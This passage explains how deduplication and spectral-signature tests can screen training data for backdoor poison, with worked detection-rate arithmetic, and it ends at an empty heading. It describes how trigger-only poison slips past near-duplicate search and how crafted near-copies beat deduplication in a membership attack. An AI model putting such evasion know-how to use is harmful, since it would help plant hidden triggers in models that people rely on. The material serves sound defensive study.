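The estimate works because the two documents' MinHash values agree with probability s. If the hash function orders shingles at random, each shingle in the union of the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash value. If the shingle with the smallest value is in both documents, it is the smallest in each, so their MinHash values agree. If it is in only one, the other document's smallest value must be larger, so they disagree. The probability of agreement is therefore the share of the union that both documents contain, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which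 is s.

This argument assumes that no two shingles get the same hash value. Real hash functions occasionally produce collisions, but these have little effect if the hash values are long enough.

The estimate from k hash functions has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s) / k)

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a Somali web corpus, uses 64 hash functions, giving an error of 0.0625 at s = 0.5. With 112 functions, the error at s = 0.75 is about 0.04. Halving the error takes four times as many functions. Broder considered 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough, though he took them all from a single random ordering by keeping its smallest values.

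### Bands and the detection curve

Signatures make each comparison fast but don't reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of signatures still takes time proportional to the square of the number of documents (*LSHBloom*, 2024).

Banding fixes this. The pipeline splits each signature into b bands of r values and uses the contents of each band as the address of a bucket. Two documents become a candidate pair if all r values agree in at least one band. The probability follows in four steps:

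1. All r values in a given band agree with probability sʳ.
2. That band fails to match with probability 1 − sʳ.
3. All b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.
4. At least one band matches with probability 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used 14 bands of 8 values to build a 15-trillion-token web corpus. For a pair with s = 0.75, a band matches with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The probability that none of the 14 bands matches is 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the pair has a 77% chance of becoming a candidate.

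The next table compares this setting with three others. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), on a language model for the energy sector, uses 20 bands of 13 values. The setting with 450 bands of 20 comes from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also uses it. The letters are swapped in the last two papers, so b is the number of values in a band.

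| Similarity s | 16 bands of 4 (SomaliWeb) | 14 bands of 8 (FineWeb) | 20 bands of 13 (EnergyGPT) | 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 98.8% | 56% | 18% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 77% | 38% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 99.98% | 92% | 68% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | over 99.99% | 98.8% | 92% | over 99.99% |

Penedo and colleagues report the same figures for their setting at 0.7 and above. *SomaliWeb v1* gives 98.4% at 0.8 and 63.2% at 0.5. These differ slightly from the values its own formula produces, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

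The formula (1/b)^(1/r) gives a quick estimate of where the curve lies, as the similarity at which the chance of a match is a little under two thirds. This similarity is 0.50 for SomaliWeb, 0.72 for FineWeb, 0.79 for EnergyGPT and 0.74 for Lee and colleagues. EnergyGPT's value is almost the same as the 0.8 threshold that its pipeline applies afterwards, so about a third of the pairs right at the threshold never reach the final check.

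Using more bands gives each pair more chances to match, so fewer pairs are missed but there are more candidates to compare. Putting more values in each band has the opposite effect. With the same 112 hash values, 28 bands of 4 would catch almost every pair at s = 0.8, but also 84% of the pairs at s = 0.5. Seven bands of 16 would catch almost no pairs at s = 0.5, but only 18% of those at s = 0.8.

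Unrelated documents account for most of the extra comparisons because there are so many of them. If all 500 billion pairs in a million-document corpus had s = 0.1, about 800 million would become candidates by chance with 16 bands of 4, compared with about 70,000 with 14 bands of 8.

Using more hashes in total allows a sharper cut-off. The 9,000 hashes in Lee and colleagues' setting separate pairs with a similarity of 0.7 from pairs at 0.8 much better than FineWeb's 112, but the pipeline has to compute and store eighty times as many. Penedo and colleagues judged that needing less computation and storage justified the extra uncertainty near the threshold.

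The uncertainty matters less for a poison screen than it appears from the table, because poison comes in groups. In a group of 250 documents where every pair has a similarity of only 0.5, each document would still match about 13 of the other 249 on average under the FineWeb setting. A later check that requires a similarity of 0.8 would discard those matches, so the list of unverified candidates is worth keeping.

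### Choosing the shingle length

Changing one word changes every shingle that contains it, so longer shingles make the comparison stricter. The two example sentences differ by one word, but their similarity depends heavily on how the pipeline cuts them:

| Shingle | Shared / total | Similarity | Chance of a match with 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 / 9 | 0.78 | 87% |
| 2 words | 6 / 10 | 0.60 | 21% |
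| 3 words | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.9% |
| 5 words | 2 / 8 | 0.25 | 0.02% |
| 7 characters | 30 / 46 | 0.65 | 37% |

One-word shingles don't capture word order, and they can make two long documents on the same topic look alike because the documents share so many common words. Broder notes that longer shingles capture order better but can be too sensitive to small changes.

The effect is much weaker in long documents. A 500-word text has 496 five-word shingles, and changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the similarity is 491/501, or 0.98. Fourteen scattered changes lower it to 0.75. A setting that works for web pages can therefore miss obvious near-copies among one-line prompts, reviews or image captions. A fine-tuning dataset of short records needs shorter shingles.

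Penedo and colleagues use five-word shingles for English web pages, while *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses five-character shingles for multilingual data. Character shingles don't require finding word boundaries, which is difficult in languages written without spaces, and a spelling change affects only the few shingles around it. However, unrelated texts in the same language can share many five-character shingles, so a given similarity score is weaker evidence of duplication than it would be with five-word shingles.

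### Verifying candidates and joining them into clusters

Two documents can share a band without being similar, so most pipelines check the candidate pairs. *SomaliWeb v1* computes each pair's exact Jaccard similarity and counts pairs at 0.8 or above as near-duplicates. Out of 1,077,804 documents, the pipeline found 196,575 that belonged to 82,679 clusters of near-duplicates. Keeping one document from each cluster removed 113,896, about 11% of the corpus.

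Lee and colleagues add a second test, so a pair counts as near-duplicates only if its Jaccard similarity and its edit similarity are both above 0.8. Edit similarity is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, divided by the length of the longer document and then subtracted from 1. Unlike Jaccard similarity, it depends on the order of the whole text.

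Other pipelines save time here. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* estimates the similarity from the signatures instead of computing it exactly. With 112 hash values, a pair whose true similarity is 0.75 has roughly a one-in-nine chance of being estimated above 0.8. The EnergyGPT pipeline picks about a tenth of the documents in each bucket and compares the others only with those. Penedo and colleagues skip the check and treat any two documents that share a band as duplicates, so about one in twenty pairs with a similarity of 0.5 also count as duplicates.

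Verification can't recover pairs that never shared a band. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about a pipeline that compares new post-training examples with a shared collection of earlier ones, using seven-character shingles and a threshold of 0.95. Every match the pipeline accepts meets the threshold, but it isn't guaranteed to find every match.

The last step joins matches into clusters. If document A matches B and B matches C, most pipelines put all three in one cluster, even if A doesn't match C. The usual algorithm, union-find, starts with each document in its own cluster and merges two clusters whenever a document in one matches a document in the other.

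A chain of matches can join documents that have nothing in common. Suppose each document in a series has nine shingles and replaces one shingle from the previous document with a new one. Neighbours share eight of ten shingles, a similarity of 0.8. Documents three steps apart share six of twelve, or 0.5, and documents nine steps apart share none. In Broder's example, each version of a much-revised paper resembles the one before, but version 100 may be quite far from version 1.

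Lee and colleagues found one cluster of 250,933 documents in C4, a public web corpus. It could be one page copied many times or a long chain of gradual changes. Measuring the similarity between randomly chosen members would distinguish the two. Broder suggests comparing each new document with a single representative of the cluster, which limits how far the cluster can drift, but the result can then depend on the order in which the documents arrive.

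### Running the search on a large corpus

People may split a corpus that is too big for one machine into parts, called shards, and search each separately, but this misses copies that fall in different shards. With 16 random shards, two copies of a document have only a one-in-sixteen chance of ending up together. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that its version of the RefinedWeb corpus had already been deduplicated in 16 shards, and that a search over the whole corpus would have removed another 45% of its 2 billion documents.

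Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each of their 96 web snapshots separately because this gave better models than deduplicating across all of them. When they removed duplicates across all 96, starting with the newest, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. In a 2013 snapshot they examined, the remaining text was worse than what they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. However, searching each snapshot separately would miss poison that appeared once in each.

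A defender can avoid the conflict by searching the whole corpus and deciding later what to delete. In *Institutional Books* (2026), the pipeline for a collection of digitised library books marks duplicate paragraphs but leaves nearly all of them in place, so each user can choose whether to drop them. In a poison screen, this also preserves clusters of near-duplicates, which may be evidence of an attack.

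Datasets that keep growing need a stored index. *PUFFER* (2026) describes one that compares each new release with itself and all earlier releases before adding the examples that remain. The shingle definition and the numbers of bands and values must stay fixed because together they define what counts as a duplicate. If the defender changes them, old and new signatures are no longer comparable and the index must be rebuilt.

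Each new batch also takes longer to process as the buckets fill up. Bore and colleagues replace the buckets with a graph that links each document to similar ones, so a search can follow the links instead of scanning long lists. On 30 million documents, the graph search found 94% to 97% of the near-duplicates that the LSH pipeline found and was up to eight times faster. The LSH pipeline had missed 8% of near-duplicates in the test on 3 million documents, so the graph's true recall could be nearer 87%.

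### Other definitions of a duplicate

MinHash treats two documents as similar if they have a large share of their shingles in common. Other methods use different definitions and find different copies:

| Method | What counts as similar | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| MinHash with LSH | A large share of the same shingles | A short passage shared by long documents; paraphrases |
| SimHash | Nearly the same overall mix of shingles | Copies with moderate edits, if the bit limit is strict |
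| Suffix array | One long run of identical tokens | Copies with a change every few words |
| Perceptual image hash | The same coarse pattern of light and dark | Cropped, rotated or mirrored copies |
| Embedding-based search | Similar vectors from a neural network | Copies that the network represents differently |

SimHash gives each document a single string of bits. It hashes every shingle to, say, 128 bits, then sets each bit of the document's string to 1 if most of the shingle hashes have a 1 in that position, and to 0 otherwise. Similar documents get strings that differ in few bits.

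*Institutional Books* applies this to 1.39 billion paragraphs and counts two as duplicates if they differ in at most 5 of 128 bits. The pipeline cuts each 128-bit string into six bands. Five differing bits can affect at most five bands, so at least one band must be identical, and searching for identical bands finds every pair within the limit. MinHash banding doesn't guarantee this. But the limit is so strict that the search would almost always miss two equally long texts with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, which would differ in about 19 bits on average.

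Computing the bit strings took 127 hours of combined machine time on four-core nodes, and comparing them took an hour and a half on a laptop. If the band values were spread evenly, the laptop would have made about 2.3 trillion comparisons, but each one takes only a few processor instructions. Comparing all pairs would have needed about 400,000 times as many comparisons.

A suffix array finds passages that repeat exactly. The method joins the whole corpus into one long sequence and sorts all its suffixes. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end. For "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that start with the same text end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do, so one pass through the list finds every repeat.

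Lee and colleagues searched for runs of at least 50 identical tokens, because shorter repeats are often common phrases. They found no false positives when they checked 25-token matches by hand, and doubled that length to be safe. In C4, 7.18% of the tokens were part of a repeated run. One 61-word sentence appeared 61,036 times in the training data.

MinHash would miss many such repeats. If two 1,000-word documents share only a 50-word passage, they have 46 five-word shingles in common out of 1,946, a Jaccard similarity of 0.02. Broder proposed a second measure, containment, for when one text appears inside another. It divides the number of shared shingles by the size of the smaller document's shingle set, so a 100-word notice copied whole into a 1,000-word page scores 1, while the Jaccard similarity is about 0.1.

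A suffix array, by contrast, can miss near-duplicate pages built from a template, because a new name or date every few words can break up every long match. In C4, 23% of the documents that Lee and colleagues' MinHash search removed had no 50-token match. Texts shorter than 50 tokens can't match at all, which ruled out 90% of the documents in a dataset of single news sentences. The array for the 350 gigabytes of C4 also took up 1.5 terabytes, and building it took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 cores and 768 gigabytes of memory.

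For images, a perceptual hash serves a similar purpose to SimHash. A common version shrinks the picture to a small greyscale grid and records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour. Resizing or recompressing an image changes its checksum completely but changes few of these bits. Adding a small trigger also changes few bits, so a marked copy still matches its original, but two different photographs with the same trigger don't match each other.

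Embedding-based deduplication compares items by meaning, as represented by a neural network. SemDeDup, the best-known example, runs every item through a pretrained network, clusters the resulting vectors, and compares pairs within each cluster by cosine similarity. It then keeps one item from each set of very similar ones. This can catch paraphrases that share no five-word shingle. *Institutional Books* cites work by SemDeDup's developers, Abbas and colleagues (2023), as evidence that removing semantic duplicates does little harm to the trained model.

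Embedding the whole corpus with a neural network takes far more computation than hashing it, and the matches are harder to interpret. Two reports of the same football game may have very similar vectors even if they share no copied text. A reviewer can see exactly which words two documents share when shingles are used, but embeddings provide only a similarity score, and the reviewer has to work out why the score is high.

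## Reading duplicate clusters for signs of poison

A deduplication pipeline normally keeps one document from each cluster and deletes the rest. To use the same run as a poison screen, the defender writes a cluster report before deleting anything. The report is a table with one row per cluster, listing how many copies there are, who published them, when they appeared and how they differ. Deletion destroys this information, so if 240 accounts published the same text in one week, the remaining copy looks like any other document.

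*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual web corpus whose pipeline keeps one document per duplicate cluster and records how many the cluster contained. A poison screen also needs the labels or answers, the list of pairs that matched, and a record of which copy the pipeline would have kept. The full text of every member should go into storage that the training job can't read.

### Ranking the clusters

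Here is a made-up report for a fine-tuning dataset of questions and answers from websites:

| Cluster | Copies now | Copies in the last delivery | Publishers | Answers | How the copies differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,100 | 3,950 | 3,900 | All the same | Name of the website |
| B | 310 | 0 | 290 | All the same | Headline |
| C | 240 | 2 | 235 | All the same | Product and city |
| D | 60 | 30 | 31 | 30 of one, 30 of another | 30 copies have the same extra phrase |
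| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | Two different ones | One spelling |

Cluster D deserves the first look because its questions are nearly identical, but the answer changes wherever the extra phrase appears, which is how a backdoor behaves. The 30 copies with the phrase are also all new and come from one publisher. Cluster E has conflicting answers too, but it is not unusual for two websites to answer the same question differently. Cluster A would come first if the clusters were sorted by size, but it is probably a cookie notice.

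B and C look alike in the table because in each, hundreds of publishers released the same text within a short time. To tell them apart, the defender has to look outside the dataset. B is harmless if the text traces back to a news agency. C is more worrying if most of the 235 accounts are new or if they all link to the same address.

Some signs of poison are visible only when clusters are compared. If an attacker adds one phrase to 200 unrelated documents whose originals are also in the corpus, the search returns 200 clusters of two, each too small to attract attention. The defender therefore needs to extract the difference within each pair and count how often each difference recurs. A phrase that recurs in 200 pairs is worth checking, but a harmless edit can produce the same count, such as 200 websites changing "2025" to "2026" in their footers.

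Conflicting labels are also more informative when considered together. If annotators chose wrong labels at random in a ten-class dataset, each would be "bird" one time in nine, and the probability of 20 wrong labels all being "bird" would be about 10⁻¹⁹. But real annotators confuse cats with dogs far more often than with lorries, so the fair comparison is with the usual rate of mistakes between the same two classes.

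For web text, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, suggest treating a page as higher risk if new user comments appear between crawls, and flagging pages where anyone can post without logging in. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 crawled pages they scanned, so these checks would apply to a small part of a crawl.

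No established formula combines the signals into one score. A simple approach is to rank the clusters by each signal separately, within each type of source, and read the top few in each ranking.

### A marked image and its original

Suppose a dataset contains one of the marked aeroplanes from Tran and colleagues' experiment, a copy labelled "bird" with one pixel turned grey, along with the original photograph labelled "aeroplane". Comparing the pair can expose the grey pixel as the trigger.

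A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels. One perceptual hash shrinks the image to nine columns and eight rows of grey cells, then compares each cell with the one to its right, which gives 64 bits. If each cell is a simple average of the pixels it covers, changing one pixel affects one cell, or two if the pixel lies across a boundary, so at most three bits can change. A search that allows four differing bits will match the altered image to the original.

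The defender then subtracts one image from the other. The result is zero at all but one of the 1,024 pixels. A single pair like this could be a damaged file, but 250 pairs that differ at the same pixel, all relabelled from "aeroplane" to "bird", would be very hard to explain as an accident.

Lossy compression leaves small differences all over the subtracted image, but averaging over many pairs reduces them. If compression typically shifts a pixel by 3 brightness levels in a random direction, the average over 250 pairs has an error of about 3/√250, or 0.2 levels. A mark that darkens its pixel by 50 levels on average would still show up as a difference of about 50.

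Even if only 25 of the 250 marked images had originals in the dataset, those 25 pairs would reveal the mark's position and colour. The defender could then search every image labelled "bird" for the same grey pixel. That search would also return some real birds against grey backgrounds, but the defender would have far fewer images to inspect than the whole class.

Comparing copies with their originals fails if the dataset doesn't contain the originals. It also fails if the pipeline searches each class separately to save time, because it then never compares an original labelled "aeroplane" with a copy labelled "bird".

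### Clusters that look normal

Conflicting labels appear only when the dataset also contains a clean version of the poisoned example. An attacker who writes all the text from scratch can give every copy the same answer, in fluent prose and the correct format. In their experiments, Graf and colleagues planted some text in the form of short questions and answers recommending one carmaker or aircraft manufacturer over its rival. A cluster of these would look much like ordinary marketing.

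Plenty of harmless text forms clusters of the same shape. Software projects copy a standard licence and change the name and year, and newspapers print the same agency story on the same day. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) gives the example of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow an almost identical template but differ in the name and a few facts.

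Harmless clusters also far outnumber poisoned ones. The Somali web corpus from the previous section had 82,679 clusters. Suppose five were poison and a rule flagged all five, along with 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would have about 830 clusters to read, and only 0.6% would be poison. A reviewer could manage that many, but deleting every flagged cluster automatically would remove mostly clean text.

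### What deletion leaves in the dataset

Keeping one copy per cluster works well against repetitive poison. If 250 poisoned documents come from one template and are all in the same cluster, only one remains. The gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues tested failed with 100 documents, so one would almost certainly be too few for it to work.

Deduplication works less well against poison when the duplicates are a marked image and its original. If the pipeline keeps one of the two at random, it keeps the poisoned copy half the time. From 250 such pairs, about 125 poisoned images would remain. The originals that could have exposed them would be gone, so a second duplicate search would not find these pairs.

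Other rules for choosing which copy to keep can be worse. A text pipeline that keeps the longest version will keep the poisoned copy whenever the attacker's only change was to add a phrase. Keeping the oldest copy from the most trusted source is safer, if the dates are reliable. For clusters with conflicting labels, the defender can hold back every member until someone has reviewed them.

Deleting every member of a cluster removes the clean original along with the poison. It also lets anyone who can add to the dataset get a clean example deleted by submitting a copy of it.

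Some developers repeat certain documents after deduplication. *FineWeb2* uses the stored cluster sizes to decide which documents to repeat during training, which improved results even in languages where deduplication itself had little effect. If the document kept from a cluster is poisoned, this step could repeat it. The defender should therefore review the cluster report before anyone sets the repetition rates.

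### Documents that share only a trigger

Near-duplicate search relies on poisoned documents resembling one another across most of their text, which a backdoor doesn't require. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study have different openings and random endings, and are meant to share only the trigger.

Suppose two documents each have 800 different five-word shingles and share only one, a five-word trigger. Their Jaccard similarity is

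s = 1 / (800 + 800 − 1) = 1/1,599 ≈ 0.0006

Putting this into the banding formula gives a chance of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ that the two documents share a bucket under FineWeb's setting of 14 bands of 8. SomaliWeb's much looser setting, 16 bands of 4, gives about 2.4 × 10⁻¹².

A larger attack isn't much easier to find this way. 250 such documents form 31,125 pairs, and the chance of any match under the looser setting is about one in 13 million. Half a million documents would form 125 billion pairs, which would produce 0.3 matches on average. Two documents of this size would have to share about 650 of their 800 shingles to have a 50% chance of matching under FineWeb's setting.

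A shorter trigger is even harder to find. Documents that share a two-word trigger have no five-word shingle in common unless some of the neighbouring words also match.

Loosening the search doesn't solve the problem. If FineWeb's 112 hash values were split into 112 bands of one value each, the two poisoned documents would match 7% of the time. But two unrelated documents with 1% of their shingles in common would match 68% of the time, so false matches would far outnumber real ones. Containment, Broder's measure of how much of one text appears in another, is no better, because it is only 1/800 for the two poisoned documents.

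### Searching for the shared phrase

Searching for the trigger phrase directly works even when the documents containing it are otherwise dissimilar. An n-gram frequency comparison counts every run of n words and compares the counts with those in the reference data, as in the earlier check. A trigger that occurs 250 times in the new data and never in the reference would have an extreme score. An exact-substring search with a suffix array can find the same phrase without fixing its length in advance, but the usual minimum match length of 50 tokens is too long for most triggers.

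Lowering the minimum length to five words finds short triggers, but it also finds stock phrases such as "all rights reserved by the". Shilov and colleagues counted more than 700,000 sequences that each occur at least 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose publishers had already removed near-duplicate documents. A trigger with 250 occurrences would rank below all of them. One person spending ten seconds on each sequence would need about a working year to read them all.

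Comparing with a reference corpus removes old stock phrases but leaves newer phrases, such as the names of recent films, products and politicians. The defender can shorten the list by counting each domain once and ignoring phrases that always occur inside a longer repeated passage, such as lines from a licence. Names still remain because they also appear in many different contexts.

The text that follows each phrase can also help. If ordinary prose repeatedly turns into random tokens after the same five words, that phrase is clearly suspicious. But this check requires guessing what the attacker wants the model to do. If the trigger is already a common word, poisoning may hardly change its frequency.

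### Copies with some words changed

Passages with some words changed fall between exact copies and documents that share only a trigger. Deduplication often leaves these passages in the data, and Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model learns from them.

Researchers inserted artificial 100-token passages, along with altered copies, into the training data of four language models with roughly one to three billion parameters. To measure memorisation, they tested how well an attack could distinguish the inserted passages from similar ones that were not in the training data. They then worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same result. An altered copy that counts for 0.6 has 60% of an exact copy's effect on memorisation.

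Copies with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65, and copies with half the tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

A near-duplicate search stops detecting these copies much sooner. A passage with ten random tokens replaced keeps about 56 of its 96 five-token shingles on average, so its Jaccard similarity to the original is 56/136, or 0.41. If the passage is the whole document, it has about a 1% chance of matching the original under FineWeb's setting. By Shilov and colleagues' measure, 250 such copies would be equivalent to at least 150 exact ones.

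Wording mattered more than meaning. Paraphrases by GPT-4o counted for 0.34 and those by a smaller Llama model for 0.13, and the GPT-4o versions kept more of the original word sequences. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised the figure only from 0.54 to 0.65. So for this kind of memorisation, a search based on shared words is more suitable than one based on similar meaning, even though it misses many copies.

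Such copies are common in real data. SlimPajama's publishers had removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, using 13-word shingles, which cut the corpus by about half. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each and found, on average, another 4,000 altered copies of each within 14 edits. They estimated that also removing repeated 50-token runs would leave about 2,500 copies per passage within 20 edits. They extrapolated these counts from 5% of the corpus. They also chose highly repetitive passages on purpose, so a typical passage would have far fewer copies.

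In an earlier version of *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) examined repeated passages in the Pile, another public corpus. Almost 30% of the passages had at least one altered copy with no more than four tokens replaced.

None of these experiments planted a backdoor. Memorising a passage is different from learning to respond to a trigger, so a copy that counts for 0.6 here may count for more or less in an attack. But the results show that an altered copy that deduplication misses can still affect the model.

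### Using deduplication to learn about the data

Deduplication can also leak information about the dataset to an outsider. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with CIFAR-10. The attacker wants to know whether a particular image is in the training data, and can contribute examples and query the finished model.

An attacker who wants to know whether an image is in the training set can contribute a copy of it with a wrong label. Deduplication ignores labels, so if the original is present and the pipeline deletes every copy of a duplicated image, it deletes both the original and the mislabeled copy. If the original is absent, the mislabeled copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker can then infer whether the original was there by checking whether the model has learned it.

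This method identified 98% of the images that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 0.01% of those that were not. Without deduplication, the best attack in the comparison identified 6.3% at the same error rate. When the pipeline kept one of each set of exact duplicates, the method identified 40.9%, because the pipeline sometimes kept the wrong copy even though the original was present.

Deduplication defeated an older attack that planted several exact copies of the same mislabelled image. The pipeline recognised the copies as duplicates of one another whether or not the original was present, and the attack's success rate fell to about 1% or less.

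To get around this, Debenedetti and colleagues made eight marked copies that each matched the original but not one another. The matching threshold was a similarity of 0.9, and each copy had a similarity of about 0.9 to the original and about 0.81 to the other copies. The attack then identified 90.4% of the images even when the pipeline kept one copy.

In a cluster report, those copies would form a star, with the original in the middle and no matches between the outer members. Ordinary copies of a page usually match one another as well as the original. The defender can see the difference only if the report stores the matched pairs, since a list of members looks the same in both cases. A star can also form when several websites excerpt different parts of a long article.

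Debenedetti and colleagues point out that poison filters have the same weakness if they remove examples for resembling others. They still recommend deduplication, because models leak far more about data that appears many times. For a poison screen, the risk is greatest when outsiders can contribute to the dataset and query the resulting model, and when the examples are private.

### Tests of deduplication against poison

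Nobody appears to have published a direct test of near-duplicate search as a backdoor screen, in which researchers plant known poisoned documents and report the search's recall and false-positive rate. Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb after its publishers had deduplicated it, so the poisoned documents never went through that step.

The closest test is Graf and colleagues' study of web comments. In a simulation, they replaced real comments on crawled pages with planted ones, then ran the pages through text extraction and the filters from an open language-model pipeline. A document-level deduplication filter did not change how many planted comments survived. This was a side result for one pipeline and one kind of poison, so it is weak evidence about how deduplication affects whole documents written from a template.

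The filter would have had little effect even on identical comments, because the comments averaged only 37.5 words. Under FineWeb's setting, two otherwise different 800-shingle pages that shared one such comment would have about a one in two trillion chance of matching.

Comparing the comments separately from the pages would make identical ones easy to find. Graf and colleagues recommend extracting user comments separately so they can have their own filters. The comparison works best before quality filtering, because only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments got through the later filters. For every 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus, the extracted text would have contained about 4,500, a much larger cluster to find.

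## The spectral-signature test, step by step

A near-duplicate search won't match poisoned examples that share only a trigger, but a network trained on them may represent them with similar vectors. The spectral-signature test, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018 along with the marked aeroplanes, looks for that similarity. The spectrum of a set of vectors describes how much they vary in each direction, and the signature is the extra variation that a group of poisoned examples causes.

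### The procedure

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example through the network and record its representation from a late layer.
3. Take the examples with one label, average their representations, and subtract the average from each. This step is called centring.
4. Find the top singular direction v, the direction along which the centred vectors vary most.
5. Give each example i a spectral score, the square of its centred representation's projection on v. With r(i) for the representation and r̄ for the average, the score is ((r(i) − r̄) · v)².
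6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The removal budget is 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples that the defender assumes.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every label, discard the network, and train a new one from scratch on the remaining data.

Here is the test on a made-up class of eight images, with representations of two numbers each instead of several thousand:

| Image | Representation | After subtracting the average, (4, 4) | Spectral score |
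|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (0, 4) | (−4, 0) | 16 |
| Clean 2 | (1, 4) | (−3, 0) | 9 |
| Clean 3 | (2, 4) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Clean 4 | (3, 5) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean 5 | (3, 3) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean 6 | (3, 4) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Poisoned 1 | (9, 4) | (5, 0) | 25 |
| Poisoned 2 | (11, 4) | (7, 0) | 49 |

The centred vectors vary almost entirely in their first number, so v is (1, 0) and each vector's score is the square of its first number. A defender who assumes that two images are poisoned removes the three with the highest scores, which are the two poisoned images and the first clean one.

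That clean image is on the opposite side of the average from the poison, and it scores highly only because squaring ignores the sign. Squaring is still necessary because −v is a top singular direction whenever v is, and the defender can't tell in advance which of the two points toward the poison. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on making models unlearn backdoors, describes a version that skips the squaring and flags scores well above the mean. If v pointed away from the poison, that version would give the poisoned examples the lowest scores.

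The test needs only the first direction from the singular value decomposition, so it shouldn't be too slow for large applications, a concern one reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper raised. The defender can find this direction by starting with a random vector, multiplying it by the matrix of representations and then by the matrix's transpose, rescaling it, and repeating until the vector barely changes. For 5,000 images with representations of 4,096 numbers each, a hundred rounds take about four billion multiplications, far fewer than training the network.

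Memory can be a bigger problem. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, reports that a standard routine for the full decomposition repeatedly ran out of memory on matrices of about 5,000 by 8,192, and that switching to a different routine fixed this.

### Why a trained network amplifies the trigger

A network trains on 250 marked aeroplanes labelled "bird" and thousands of unmarked ones labelled "aeroplane". The grey pixel is the only consistent difference between the two groups. Unless the network memorises the marked images one by one, it has to respond to the pixel strongly enough to outweigh the wings, the engines and everything else that suggests an aeroplane.

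By the later layers, the marked images therefore share a strong feature that images of real birds lack. According to *SCRUB-FL*, the marked images' representations become more aligned with one another than with those of clean examples in the same class.

Tran and colleagues also ran the test directly on the pixels, and it failed even without data augmentation, the random flips and shifts during training that would have moved the mark around.

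Some rough arithmetic suggests why. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. If each number runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves the image by a distance of at most √3. Such a mark on 5% of a class adds at most 0.05 × 0.95 × 3, or about 0.14, to the variance, by the formula derived below. Suppose the photographs differ in overall brightness with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance in the direction where all 3,072 numbers rise together is then 3,072 × 0.1², or about 31, so the test would pick out unusually bright and dark photographs.

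Simpler statistics didn't work well on the learned representations either. When Tran and colleagues plotted the length of each image's vector, the clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially. Projecting the vectors onto a random direction worked no better. In d dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1/√d of any displacement, which is 1/64 for these 4,096-dimensional vectors.

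### The variance that poison adds

Suppose a share e of the examples with one label is poison, and the average poisoned representation differs from the average clean one by a vector D. The effect on the covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction, follows in four steps:

1. The average of the whole class shifts from the clean average by eD.
2. The clean examples, a share 1 − e of the class, are now centred at −eD. This contributes (1 − e)e²DDᵀ to the covariance.
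3. The poisoned examples, a share e, are centred at (1 − e)D. This contributes e(1 − e)²DDᵀ.
4. The two contributions add up to e(1 − e)DDᵀ.

DDᵀ adds variance only along the direction of D. The rest of the covariance is the spread within each group, weighted by that group's share of the data.

If e = 0.05, the displacement has length 6, and both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, the poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance along D, raising it from 1 to 2.71. The variance stays at 1 in every direction perpendicular to D, so the top singular direction is D, apart from sampling error.

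Along this direction, the clean examples are centred at −0.3 and the poisoned ones at 5.7. Their average spectral scores are about 1.1 and 33.5. Suppose a class of 5,000 contains 250 poisoned examples, and both groups have bell-shaped spreads. With a removal budget of 375, the test would almost certainly remove all 250 poisoned examples and 125 clean ones.

The signal weakens quickly as the poison share falls. With the same displacement and a share of 1%, the poison adds only 0.36 to the variance. A natural direction with a variance of 1.5 would then be the top one, and the test would score the examples along it instead.

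Tran and colleagues' measurements on the birds allow a comparison with a real network. Adding the marked aeroplanes moved the average representation by 6.19 and raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. Their plots use 500 poisoned images, a share of 1/11. If the measurements use the same share, the displacement is 11 times the shift in the average, or about 68, and the poison adds (1/11) × (10/11) × 68², or about 380, to the variance along D.

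Squaring a singular value and dividing by the number of images gives the variance in its direction. The top variance was 285 for the clean birds and 473 with the poison. The poison accounts for about 380 of that, so the images can't have varied much along D otherwise, which means the aeroplanes had given the class a new main direction.

### The separability lemma

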